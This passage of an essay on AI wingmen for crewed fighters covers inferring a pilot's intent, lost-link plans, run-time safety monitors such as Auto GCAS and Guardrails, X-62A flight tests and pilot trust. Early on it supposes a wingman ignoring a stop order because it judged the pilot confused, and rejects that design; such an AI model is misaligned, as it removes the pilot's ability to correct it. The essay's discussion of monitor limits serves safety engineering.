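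Suppose the pilot gives the wrong answer one time in ten. With the original values, the range of probabilities in which the wingman should ask shrinks from 0.20–0.98 to about 0.63–0.97. The lower limit rises so much because unlikely readings of the pilot's intent are usually wrong, and a mistaken "yes" to one of them loses 100 points. So a wingman shouldn't ask a distracted pilot to confirm an unlikely reading, especially since people in the transparency experiments were often too ready to agree with software.

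The same arithmetic could lead a wingman to disregard an order to stop because it judged the pilot confused. That would be a bad design, because the wingman could also be wrong about the pilot. The pilot's reliability should affect when the wingman asks questions, but the wingman should always obey an order to stop.

The argument also fails if the pilot's real goal isn't on the software's list. In the earlier thunderstorm example, the software wrongly gave a probability of 0.71 that the pilot was returning to base. At 0.71 the wingman would ask, and the pilot would correct it. But after two more observations like the first, the probability would rise to 0.99, and the wingman would act as if the pilot were returning to base without asking. One remedy is for the wingman to ask before any major change of task, however high the probability, as long as the link works.

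### After the link fails

In the off-switch game, switching off has a value of zero. But a jet can't stop and wait as a ground robot often can, so "holding back" has to mean flying some particular path. The Swedish experts disagreed over whether a wingman out of contact should carry on, land or even be shot down.

The best way to handle a lost link is to decide with the pilot before take-off what the wingman will do. A useful contingency plan includes a series of steps as well as a destination. For example, the wingman might carry on for the first minute, since many dropouts are brief, then climb to try to restore the link, fly to a meeting point after five minutes, and go home at a set fuel level. A pilot who knows the plan can predict where the wingman will be. The timer should start from the last message that both sides know got through, because a link can fail in only one direction, leaving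 one side unaware.

The plan can also include limits. *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology*, by Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, argues that people can supervise such machines ethically without constant communication if the orders state no-fly zones, time limits and permission requirements in a form that software can read and check. Under such orders, the wingman can't take an action that needs permission while the link is down, whatever p is.

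The briefing should also cover how the wingman may depart from the plan, so that the pilot doesn't mistake a sensible departure for a malfunction. If the pilot knows that the wingman may go around a threat and must then rejoin its route, a detour followed by a return will look normal. That won't reassure a pilot who has seen only the first half of the detour, so the pilot should also know how long to wait before assuming that something has gone wrong.

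Carsten Meyer and Axel Schulte at Bundeswehr University Munich have studied this problem for teams of fighters and drones. *Conditional Behavior* (2021) presents their method for delegating to uncrewed vehicles when the data link is only selectively available. For a wingman, a conditional order might be "if you lose me and a radar locks on to you, leave the area; otherwise finish the search". The pilot makes the decision in advance, and the wingman only has to detect which condition applies, which is usually easier than inferring what the pilot wants.

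Meyer and Schulte later implemented and evaluated reactive drone behaviours that the pilot controls, in work listed for January 2022 in University of the Bundeswehr Munich's *Publications*. With Tobias Kreutz, they also studied how estimated mission data affects a mission commander's awareness of the situation during a link loss. Estimates could help a commander keep track of the drones, but the commander could also mistake them for reported data. The estimates should be more accurate when the drones follow conditions the commander set, because the estimation software can use the same conditions.

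No plan covers everything, so the wingman may still have to rely on its last reading of the pilot's intent, which becomes less reliable over time. Suppose the reading had a 0.98 probability of being correct when the link failed, and that pilots in this kind of fight change their minds at random, about once every ten minutes. After t minutes, the probability that the reading still holds is 0.98 × e^(−t/10). This falls below 0.91 after 45 seconds, so the wingman should no longer switch on its radar based on that reading. If the penalty for holding back is 20, it can still do so for three minutes. It could keep making moves that are easy to undo, such as staying closer to the pilot, for almost 11 minutes.

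The wingman therefore loses authority as its confidence falls, starting with the riskiest actions. A pilot couldn't follow a continuously changing probability, so designers would do better to turn it into a few fixed stages that pilots can learn. New evidence could restore some of the authority, for instance if the wingman's own sensors showed the pilot starting an attack they had briefed together. Weapons need stricter rules than this calculation provides, and a later section covers those rules.

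### Getting the pilot to reveal the goal

A wingman that can't ask what the pilot intends could still act so that the pilot's next move reveals it. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (September 2026), Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues tested this idea on robots that cook and play hide-and-seek.

The method looks for *critical decision points*, situations where people with different goals would do different things next. Someone making a salad and someone making a stew both fetch kale, but one puts it in a bowl and the other in a pan. The robot simulates a few moves ahead and picks an action that both helps with the task and brings a critical decision point closer. In the kitchen, it fetches things that many recipes need. This helps whatever the person is cooking, and it leaves them fewer uninformative steps to do, so their actions soon reveal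 their goal.

In simulations with 30 recipes, which took 18.7 steps on average, the team wasted 0.7 steps per meal, compared with between 7 and 11 with three other methods. One of these methods chose actions mainly for the information they would provide, and the robot often fetched ingredients that the recipe didn't need.

The hide-and-seek robot showed itself to make the hider flee, then moved out of sight and watched which way the hider went once the danger seemed to have passed. In tests with real robots, it caught the hider in 27 time steps on average. A robot that searched at random took 39 steps longer, and one that only tried to get close took 24 steps longer.

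Software or one of the researchers played the human in all of these tests. The method also assumes that the person makes no mistakes, never changes goals and has a goal on the robot's list. The person and the robot take turns, and neither may wait. None of these assumptions holds in air combat, where the wingman often needs the option to wait.

A pilot would probably accept the cooking version, which seems fairly harmless. If the pilot might want to continue the search or go home, the wingman could first photograph a ship that lies on the way to both, and meanwhile see which way the pilot turns. Many human wingmen would do much the same. Little is lost, because the wingman only chooses among actions that are useful anyway.

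Pilots would have good reason to reject anything closer to the hide-and-seek version. A wingman could learn a lot by leaving the pilot's exposed side uncovered and watching the reaction, but it would be experimenting on someone in danger. Even a mild nudge would make the wingman harder to predict. It could also push the pilot to commit to a plan too early, when they may have meant to keep their options open.

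While the link works, asking the pilot a short question is more honest than making a move to reveal the pilot's intent, and usually easier. After a link loss, such a move could be worthwhile if the pilot has agreed to it at the briefing and can recognise it. For example, the wingman might turn towards the tanker for ten seconds, which the pilot would understand as a question, and carry on only if the pilot turned too.

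## What keeps a misread intention from causing harm?

Even a wingman that asks good questions and has a sensible fallback plan will sometimes misread its pilot. The harm this causes depends on the kind of mistake and how many chances there are to catch it.

| Failure | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | The pilot turns to avoid a storm, and the wingman infers that the mission is over | Showing the pilot the inferred goal |
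| Right goal, unwanted method | The wingman identifies the ship but flies close enough for the crew to see it | Priorities and limits from the pilot |
| Outdated reading | The pilot gives up the attack after the link fails, and the wingman continues it | Authority that shrinks with time |
| Conflicting readings | One wingman infers an attack and another infers a retreat | One inference for the whole group |
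| Forged or distorted signal | An enemy records an order to go home and retransmits it later | Orders with a digital signature and a time stamp |

Conflicting readings become more likely as the group grows. If four wingmen each read the pilot's intent correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, all four will be right only about 66% of the time. Software in the fighter could instead infer the intent once and send the result to all of them. The wingmen would then act on the same reading, but 10% of the time they would all be wrong.

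Forgery is a bigger problem for inferences than for orders, because a digital signature can show that an order came from the pilot, but a turn has no signature to check. An enemy who interferes with satellite navigation could shift the wingman's estimate of its own position, which might make the pilot's turn look like a different manoeuvre.

### One mistake from start to finish

Take the earlier example of the pilot who flies around a thunderstorm, and suppose that almost everything goes wrong:

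1. The software, which has no goal for avoiding weather, becomes almost certain that the pilot is returning to base. Engineers could have prevented this by adding the goal.
2. The wingman could still ask before such a big change of task, but it doesn't.
3. The tablet displays the inferred goal, but the pilot is watching the storm and doesn't correct it.
4. The wingman abandons the search and flies after the pilot, who could still order it back.
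5. The pilot rounds the storm and heads back towards the search area, straight at the wingman. Collision-avoidance software can still turn the wingman away.
6. The ship they were looking for sails through the area while nobody is watching.

The question, the display and the recall order give the pilot three chances to catch the mistake. If each caught 80% of mistakes independently, only one in 125 would get past all three. But all three depend on the same pilot's attention. A pilot who is too busy to read the display will probably also miss the question, so the share of mistakes that get past all three could be much closer to one in five.

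The collision-avoidance software doesn't depend on the pilot's attention or on why the wingman is flying towards the fighter, but it does nothing about the ship.

### How run-time assurance works

Run-time assurance uses a simple, verified monitor to override a complex controller that is about to break a safety limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with an example of a wingman that must never come within 30 metres of its leader.

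The *constraint set* contains every situation in which the aircraft are at least 30 metres apart. A situation in this set can still be unsafe, because a wingman 31 metres away could be approaching too fast to avoid a collision. The monitor therefore needs a smaller *safe set*, which contains only situations from which the wingman can always stay at least 30 metres away.

Suppose the wingman is closing on its leader at 50 metres per second, and its only way out is to slow down, which it can do by 10 metres per second every second. If v is the closing speed and a is the deceleration, the smallest safe distance is:

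30 + v²/(2a)

Here that is 30 + 125 = 155 metres. At 100 metres the wingman hasn't broken the limit yet, but it can no longer avoid breaking it.

Real aircraft can also turn, climb and descend, so engineers often can't write the safe set as a formula. The monitor can instead simulate an escape many times a second:

1. The complex controller, which might be a neural network or a human, proposes a command.
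2. The monitor predicts what would happen if the wingman began a backup manoeuvre now, such as turning away.
3. It checks that the predicted path stays within every limit and ends in a state the wingman can safely maintain, such as flying in a circle.
4. If the path passes with some margin to spare, the proposed command goes through unchanged.
5. If the margin has almost gone, a switch gives control to the backup manoeuvre.
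6. The complex controller gets control back as soon as the aircraft is safe again or, in some designs, once the aircraft meets a stricter condition.

The monitor doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, so engineers can verify the monitor once and keep using it when the controller changes. This would suit AI wingmen, whose mission software may come from several companies. Hobbs and colleagues add that run-time assurance shouldn't replace having some confidence in the controller itself.

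The guarantee also depends on an accurate model of the aircraft. In the example, suppose the wingman can actually slow by only 8 metres per second every second. It would then need about 156 metres to stop closing, so if it started braking at 155 metres, it would hit its leader. A larger margin would help, but it would also make the monitor interrupt unnecessarily more often.

Such an error can arise without anyone's intent being misread. For example, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. A monitor that used the same wrong figures might have predicted a recovery the aircraft couldn't perform.

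### The system that pulls fighters out of dives

The best evidence that run-time assurance works comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16s in 2014. In this system, the complex controller is the human pilot. DVIDS's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, often because the pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious.

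The computer compares a digital map of the terrain with the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) describes this prediction as a central component of most such systems. When the predicted path touches the terrain profile, the aircraft rolls upright and pulls up at about 5 g, as Thuloweit explains in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*.

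In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds while the instructor, in another aircraft, shouted at the student to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots in 12 F-16s. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the same count. The system has also saved at least one F-22 pilot, in Alaska in June 2020, and Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* mentions two more F-22 incidents that involved it. At the time of that article, the system was on every active F-22, nearly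 every Air Force F-35A and about two-thirds of F-16s. The Air Force is still expanding and upgrading it on the F-16, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

This is an impressive record, although a count of saves leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent and any times it interrupted a pilot needlessly. To avoid such interruptions, its designers ranked its requirements as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions", in that order, and made it wait until after a pilot would normally have pulled up. The next section discusses how this affected pilots' trust.

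Auto GCAS contains no machine learning. It needs to infer little about what the pilot wants because almost no pilot wants to hit the ground, but very few of a pilot's other intentions are that certain.

### Safe but unwanted

A monitor can enforce any measurable limit, such as separation, altitude or the boundaries of an area, but it can't detect whether a safe manoeuvre is what the pilot wanted. In the thunderstorm example, the wingman stays at a legal altitude, inside the mission area and well clear of everyone while the ship gets away. If the wingman misreads a turn and switches on its radar, it reveals both aircraft without breaking any flight-safety limit.

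Hobbs and Li describe three classes of AI safety problem. *Specification* is about whether people have correctly described the behaviour they want, *robustness* is about whether the system behaves reliably across a wide range of conditions, and *assurance* is about whether people can understand the system. A misread intention is close to a specification problem. The monitor can enforce a specification, but it can't add requirements that people left out.

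Pilots can guard against misread intentions by stating more of their intent as limits. Software can easily check a limit such as "Keep the radar off until I release it", and a monitor could block any earlier command to turn the radar on, whatever the wingman had inferred. This works only for limits the pilot thinks of in advance. Each new limit also rules out some actions the pilot might later want, such as using the radar to find an enemy who has already detected both aircraft.

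The backup manoeuvre could also go against the pilot's intent. Turning away from a boundary might expose the pilot's unprotected side or point the wingman at an enemy. Even avoiding the ground could be wrong for an uncrewed aircraft, because a ground-avoidance system that nobody could switch off would prevent the controlled crash that one of the Swedish experts suggested for an aircraft that has lost its link.

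### Learned controllers in a real fighter

Engineers have tested AI pilots and safety monitors on the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that software can fly. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) used the aircraft to test whether controllers trained by machine learning could dogfight safely.

The first 12 AI flight tests ran from 1 to 16 December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory says engineers could replace the onboard autonomy software in minutes. The first dogfight between the AI-flown X-62A and a human-piloted F-16 followed in September 2023. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls these the first such tests in the air.

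*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that engineers sometimes changed the flight software within a day. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose engagements, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

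Safety pilots on board could disconnect the AI at any time, but never had to during the dogfights. DARPA also reported that the AI broke none of the training rules that protect pilots, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*.

The sample is still small. Even if all 21 flights had included dogfights, a perfect record would be compatible with safety pilots needing to step in on about one flight in eight. The software also kept changing, so the flights tested many versions a few times each. At 1,200 miles per hour, an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in little more than a second, so a safety pilot has very little time to notice a problem and react.

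The dogfights were also easier than combat. The aircraft exchanged data throughout, according to TWZ's *Making Sure Wingman Drones Don't Hit Their Crewed Companions Still A Challenge* (2025), so the AI didn't have to find its opponent with its own sensors. Human operators locked onto the targets while the AI flew. The AI's goal was fixed before each engagement, so the flights provide almost no evidence about whether a machine can understand what a pilot wants.

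### A monitor that shares control

In September 2024 the X-62A flew with a monitor called Guardrails. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, designed it to blend the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre instead of switching suddenly from one to the other:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The number λ depends on the safety margin h, which is zero at the edge of the safe set:

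λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β sets how early the monitor intervenes. If β is 1, λ is about 0.05 at a margin of 3, so the pilot has almost full control. λ rises to 0.5 at a margin of 0.7 and to 1 at the edge, where the backup manoeuvre takes over completely. The backup was a level 180-degree turn, which keeps the aircraft away from a boundary without changing its height.

A human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits that Guardrails enforces. In one test the pilot tried to climb above 22,700 feet and then dive below 18,700 feet, and Guardrails kept the aircraft between the two. Guardrails completed all 14 test points over five flights, including tests of a boundary on the map and limits on g. When the pilot pulled hard against a 4 g limit, the aircraft exceeded it by a fraction of a g because it responded to the monitor's commands with a slight delay.

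Guardrails supervised only a human in these flights. The method should work the same way with an AI controller because it doesn't depend on where the commands come from. But a learned controller might issue commands faster or in stranger sequences than a test pilot would, so it needs its own flight tests.

### Finding a target and keeping clear of friends

Lockheed Martin has since tested missile-evading AI on the X-62A, again with pilots aboard who could disengage the AI (The Aviationist, 2026).

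In the HAVE HEAT programme, which ended in April, the AI used live data from an infrared sensor to find and intercept a crewed T-38 jet. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. The AI locked onto the target itself, which removed one of the main simplifications in the earlier dogfights. More elaborate tests are due in early 2027, after engineers install a new radar.

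A parallel programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested improved safety rules that stop an autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by its users. Kohler (2026), in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, gives no figures for how well the rules worked. The rules are particularly relevant to misread intentions because users can set limits that reflect what a particular pilot wants on a particular mission, not just what every pilot wants.

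Intercepting a jet is different from flying beside one for hours. In April 2025, Col. Derek Brannon, who directs the Marine Corps office that plans future aviation, said "we still have a lot to learn" about flying a drone next to an F-35 and "not hitting each other".

CCAs have since flown alongside crewed fighters and in formation with one another, which shows that the aircraft can keep apart when everyone follows a test plan. In a fight, the pilot may turn hard without warning, and a wingman that has misread the pilot may be turning the same way.

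The developers of Auto GCAS have also built a system that automatically avoids collisions between aircraft, and a combined version that prevents collisions with the ground as well. A wingman could use something similar, but it would need the fighter's position. If the link were lost, it would have to rely on its own sensors, whereas the aircraft in the X-62A dogfights had each other's data.

### Looking for hazards on paper

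Some failures are much cheaper to fix before anyone builds the aircraft. In December 2025, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, proposed a way to look for failures in the contacts between people and machines. It has five steps:

1. Draw what the human and the machine each do, in separate lanes.
2. Mark every point where information passes between them.
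3. Apply a general list of possible failures to each point.
4. Make each failure specific to the system.
5. Trace its causes backwards and its effects forwards.

The diagrams show separate cycles of observing, orienting, deciding and acting for the human and the machine, and these can run at very different speeds. This separation would be useful for an AI wingman, which might update its estimate of the pilot's intent several times while the pilot is still looking at the first estimate.

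In the paper's invented example, AI software recommends where to fit an unplanned landing into an airport's schedule. The controller might not understand the recommendation in time. This could happen because the software handles unusual data badly or because its recommendation keeps changing after small changes in the data. The controller might then ignore the software from that point on (*disuse*) or follow a recommendation without understanding it (*misuse*).

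Some designs reduce the effects of a misread intention as it passes through the system, and others make them worse. Suppose a wingman's inference about the pilot's intent keeps flipping between "searching" and "returning to base". If its route planner reacts to every flip, the wingman will zigzag. If the planner changes course only after a new reading has lasted ten seconds, the flips will do little harm, but the wingman will also respond ten seconds late when the pilot does turn for home.

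Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method but don't test whether it finds more hazards than existing methods. In their detailed example, a machine gives information to a person. When a wingman infers intention, information also flows from the pilot to the machine, and the pilot may not realise it. For example, a pilot may look at the fuel gauge out of habit, without meaning to tell the wingman anything. An analysis of an AI wingman would have to include these accidental messages, which are easy to leave off a diagram.

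### Testing an intent model

The same method includes six questions about a machine's output. These questions could also guide tests of software that infers intent, and this table lists suggested tests for an AI wingman.

| Question | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Accuracy: how often is the answer acceptable? | Give pilots secret goals and compare them with the software's inferences |
| Bias: do the errors follow a pattern? | Report results separately for each pilot and type of mission |
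| Variability: does the same input give the same answer? | Replay one recording many times |
| Stability: does a small change in the input change the answer? | Delay one button press by half a second |
| Uncertainty: does the stated confidence mean anything? | Compare it with how often the software is right |
| Robustness: what happens outside familiar conditions? | Give some pilots a goal that isn't on the software's list |

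Secret goals give testers a definite answer to check against, which a pilot's memory of a fight may not. But a pilot following instructions on a card may behave more consistently than one who is deciding freely, so tests should also include missions where pilots choose their own goals and explain them afterwards.

The test pilots must be absent from the training data, unlike most or all of the operators in Schneider's test. Holding out whole squadrons would be better still, since pilots who train together pick up the same habits. Testers should also look at the worst individual results, because an average accuracy of 93% could mean 97% for nine pilots and 60% for a tenth, who would have good reason to refuse to fly with the wingman.

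Testers need to stage rare events rather than wait for them. Showing an error rate below 2% would take about 150 cases without a mistake, as estimated in the previous section. If an emergency happened once in every 200 flights, collecting that many cases would take about 30,000 flights. Testers can produce them much faster in a simulator, but pilots who expect an emergency may not react as they would to a real one. Mixing emergencies into long, uneventful missions would help by making them harder to anticipate.

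Good overall calibration can also hide poor calibration in rare situations. Suppose the software reports a confidence of 0.98 in 1,000 cases. It is right 99.5% of the time in 950 routine cases and 70% of the time in 50 emergencies. Overall it is right in 98% of cases, so its confidence looks perfectly calibrated. But at that confidence, some of the rules in the previous section would let it act without asking, even in emergencies, where it is wrong 30% of the time. Testers therefore need to check calibration separately for situations where a mistake would do the most harm.

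The intent model has to be tested again after every update. Engineers can keep a verified safety monitor when they change the software it supervises, but no equivalent monitor can catch a wrong reading of the pilot. A change that helps the software recognise storm avoidance might make it worse at recognising a real return to base. Replaying a library of old missions would catch some of these errors cheaply. Testers would also need missions the engineers had never seen, because engineers tend to adjust the software until it passes the old ones.

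New tactics can make a model out of date even if its software hasn't changed. If pilots start turning away before an attack to draw the enemy in, a model trained on last year's flights may classify the turn as a retreat. A squadron that changes its tactics should therefore retest its AI wingmen before flying with them.

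## When do pilots trust an AI wingman, and is that trust deserved?

Testing can show how often an AI wingman misreads its pilots, but the pilots still have to decide when to rely on it. They will waste attention checking a good wingman if they doubt it, and will miss a poor one's mistakes if they trust it too much.

*Trust* is the attitude that something will help people reach their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable, a definition that Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) take from a 2004 paper by Lee and See in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*. *Reliance* is behaviour, such as letting the wingman guard one side without checking on it. *Trustworthiness* is how well the machine actually performs in a given situation.

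How much a pilot relies on a wingman can differ from how much they trust it. A pilot under attack may have no time to do anything but rely on a wingman they distrust. Another may trust the wingman completely but take over for practice.

Trust is *calibrated* when a pilot relies on the machine as much as its reliability in that situation warrants. Calibration can fail through *overreliance*, going along with the machine when it is wrong, or *disuse*, overriding or ignoring it when it is right.

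*Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) presents a test that compares three probabilities: the wingman's actual chance of success at a task, the pilot's estimate of that chance, and the pilot's own chance of success at the same task. Suppose a pilot would identify a ship correctly 85% of the time. If the pilot thinks the wingman is right 90% of the time but it is right only 75% of the time, the pilot will hand over a job they would have done better themselves. If the pilot thinks it is right 80% of the time and it is actually right 95% of the time, they will keep a job they should have handed over. When the estimate and the wingman's actual rate are both above 85%, or both below it, the pilot's error doesn't change who gets the job.

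### Why average trust says little

Suppose two pilots each fly with a wingman that makes 100 decisions, 80 of them right. Pilot A is good at spotting the wrong ones. Pilot B relies on the wingman equally often whether it is right or wrong.

| | Pilot relies | Pilot overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Wingman right | A: 76, B: 64 | A: 4, B: 16 (disuse) |
| Wingman wrong | A: 4, B: 16 (overreliance) | A: 16, B: 4 |

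Both pilots rely on the wingman 80 times out of 100, which matches its reliability, and they might give the same answers on a trust questionnaire. But A makes the right choice 92 times and B only 68. B would have made the right choice 80 times by never overriding the wingman.

A more useful measure is the gap between how often a pilot relies on the wingman when it is right and when it is wrong. For A these figures are 95% and 20%, and for B they are both 80%. To calculate them, researchers need to know when the wingman was wrong, which is easy in a simulator and hard in a real fight. Most studies of pilots' trust use less informative measures.

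### What pilots report and what they do

Questionnaires are the easiest way to measure trust, but pilots' answers may not predict what they do. Ranes and colleagues gave 17 US Army aviators four simulated jobs to do at once, including tracking a target and managing resources. Automation could take over any of the jobs, and was 70% reliable in two of the four five-minute trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

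The aviators' stated trust, measured before the trials and after each one, didn't predict how much they used the automation. They also used it about equally at both levels of reliability. But the busier they felt, the more likely they were to accept a prompt to switch the automation on.

With 17 people, the study could easily have missed a modest link between trust and use, and the aviators may have considered 70% good enough. An earlier search-and-rescue experiment by Hartzler and others did find a link. People rated their trust repeatedly during the task and were more likely to act as if they trusted the system when their ratings were high. Asking about trust during the task may work better than asking afterwards.

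### Fighter pilots and the ground-collision system

Fighter pilots' longest experience of a machine that can overrule them is with Auto GCAS, the ground-collision avoidance system. Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and several colleagues have studied pilots' trust in it. Lyons explains in Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *711 HPW researches Human-Machine Trust* that pilots didn't much like the idea at first.

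The research began with test pilots, and Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, found that these pilots' trust depended on the system rarely stepping in needlessly, on its manoeuvres matching how they preferred to fly, and on training that showed them it was reliable. This supports the designers' decision to put "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions. A more cautious system might in theory have prevented a few more crashes, but pilots who found it a nuisance would have had a reason to want it turned off.

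The next studies were of pilots in operational squadrons. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study. They asked how the pilots' opinions of Auto-GCAS had formed and changed, what stories they had heard about it, how well they understood it and whether it affected how they flew. The pilots generally received the system well. In *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model*, Hickey analysed a survey of 142 active-duty F-16 pilots, taken shortly after the system entered service.

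These studies asked pilots about their trust but didn't measure their reliance. Reliance on this system would be hard to observe, because an overreliant pilot might fly a little closer to the ground, believing the computer would step in, and a researcher would struggle to tell this from ordinary boldness.

The results are encouraging for AI wingmen because pilots came to accept a machine that takes control of their aircraft. But Auto GCAS does a single job that almost every pilot wants done, and each save becomes a dramatic story that spreads through the squadrons. Nobody will tell such stories about a wingman that correctly infers its pilot wants the north side covered.

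### Measuring trust in a dogfight

DARPA's ACE programme, which put AI pilots in the X-62A, also tried to detect whether human pilots trusted the AI during flight. The AI was meant to fly the dogfight while the human in the cockpit managed the wider battle, which works only if the human can stop watching the AI.

SoarTech, a software company, led the first phase of this work. According to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*, the team modelled pilots' trust from their interactions with the system and from physiological data. Test pilots then flew in two-seat L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa while cockpit sensors recorded their physiological responses. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) also mentions a trust event in simulators in January 2023 and plans for trust flights in the X-62A later that year, but gives no results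 for any of them.

*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022), a published study with the same kind of set-up, gives a better idea of what such sensors can show. The researchers put nine pilots through nine live-flight scenarios in which an autonomous agent controlled the pilot's own aircraft in a dogfight while the pilot did a mission management task. They recorded when pilots disengaged the agent, how much they looked over to check on it, and their mental workload, and validated these measures against questionnaires about trust.

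Highland and colleagues hadn't yet determined whether the trust they measured was too high, too low or about right. A pilot who keeps glancing at the autonomy may be anxious for no reason or may have noticed that it is flying badly. Eye tracking can't show which explanation is correct unless someone also scores the autonomy's performance at that moment.

The same problem affects a later experiment that ACE partly funded. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a system that helps pilots divide their attention between the autonomy and their other tasks. With the system on, pilots performed better, felt their workload was lower and trusted the autonomy more. The aircraft flew real combat manoeuvres, but the experimenters only simulated the autonomy's control of it. The better performance is good news, but the higher trust is an improvement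 only if the pilots had trusted the autonomy too little before. The experiment could not show whether they had, because there was no real autonomous pilot on board to compare their trust with.

The X-62A's safety pilots never disconnected the AI during the dogfights. This is only weak evidence that they trusted it, because their job is to intervene when something goes wrong, however they feel about the software.

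### An optionally piloted aeroplane

*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025), a Canadian case study, examines trust in each phase of a flight. It reviews about 200 hours of tests from 2021 to 2023 on a small two-seater that could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself, with a pilot on board or on the ground who could take over.

Two test pilots and three engineers watched recordings of their own flights and rated their trust in the software from 0 to 1. They also rated how much trust each moment had required. In this scheme, a pilot takes over when the trust required exceeds their trust in the software.

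The software required little trust from pilots during taxiing, more during take-off and the most at landing. Pilots kept a hand over the switch that disconnects the software in risky phases and moved it away in cruise. Their trust grew slowly in cruise, where the software held its path more precisely than they could.

Some of the pilots' reactions had little to do with safety. They sometimes took over during taxiing because the software accelerated and braked too gently. If the nose dropped suddenly just after take-off, they trusted the software less, even if the movement was safe. In tests that called for shaking the aircraft with rapid control movements, they accepted bigger and faster movements when they were flying than when the software was, though they knew the software had finer control.

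The recordings show what the pilots did, but the participants reconstructed the trust ratings, partly from the disconnections and body language on those recordings. The ratings therefore can't independently explain why the pilots disconnected the software. Five of the seven authors work for Ribbit, which makes the software. The study is still a useful warning that a pilot may override a wingman out of impatience, and an engineer who counted every override as distrust would be wrong.

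### Directing four simulated wingmen

The experiment that most closely resembles directing AI wingmen took place in an F-16 simulator. For *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) recruited 14 military pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience. Each directed four simulated CCAs from a tablet in missions against enemy air defences. CAE, a training and simulation company that employs both authors, funded the study.

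In each mission, participants had to attack real targets and ignore decoys. Software combined the wingmen's sensor data into a confidence score, and a score above 80% meant "treat this as a target". The scores were sometimes misleading, but participants could check them against each wingman's own data. After each decision, they learned whether they had been right.

Participants rated their trust on the tablet throughout, averaging 3.82 out of 5 in missions where the software's advice was good or started well, and 2.37 where it was bad or started badly. They also followed the advice less in the bad missions. Both results are good signs that participants calibrated their trust to the quality of the advice. It probably helped that they found out the truth within minutes, whereas a real pilot may never learn whether a destroyed radar was a decoy.

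Scielzo and Lin also conclude that people based their trust on the first few recommendations and adjusted it little when the software's accuracy changed. If so, a wingman that starts a mission well could keep a pilot's trust after it begins to fail. But for two of the four missions, the accuracy schedule in the paper's description of the design differs from the one in its results section, so this finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

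### A model of how trust changes

Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, model trust as a running tally of good and bad experiences:

expected trust = α / (α + β)

α is the weight of good experience and β is the weight of bad experience. Each success adds an amount s to α, and each failure adds an amount f to β. People differ in their starting values and in how much each success or failure counts for them.

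Suppose a pilot starts with α = 8 and β = 2, which gives a trust of 0.80. For this pilot, a success adds 1 and a failure adds 4.

| Event | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| The wingman misreads the pilot once | 8 | 6 | 0.57 |
| It then reads the pilot correctly 4 times | 12 | 6 | 0.67 |
| It reads the pilot correctly 12 more times | 24 | 6 | 0.80 |

This pilot's trust takes 16 successes to recover from one mistake. If the wingman were right 90% of the time for years, the pilot's trust would settle at about 0.69, because failures count for more than successes. This may be rational, since a misreading in combat may do far more harm than a correct reading does good.

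The model also includes hearsay. A pilot's trust in the wingman rises when a colleague reports trusting it more than the pilot does, and it rises further the more the pilot trusts that colleague. This would cover the stories that F-16 pilots told each other about Auto GCAS.

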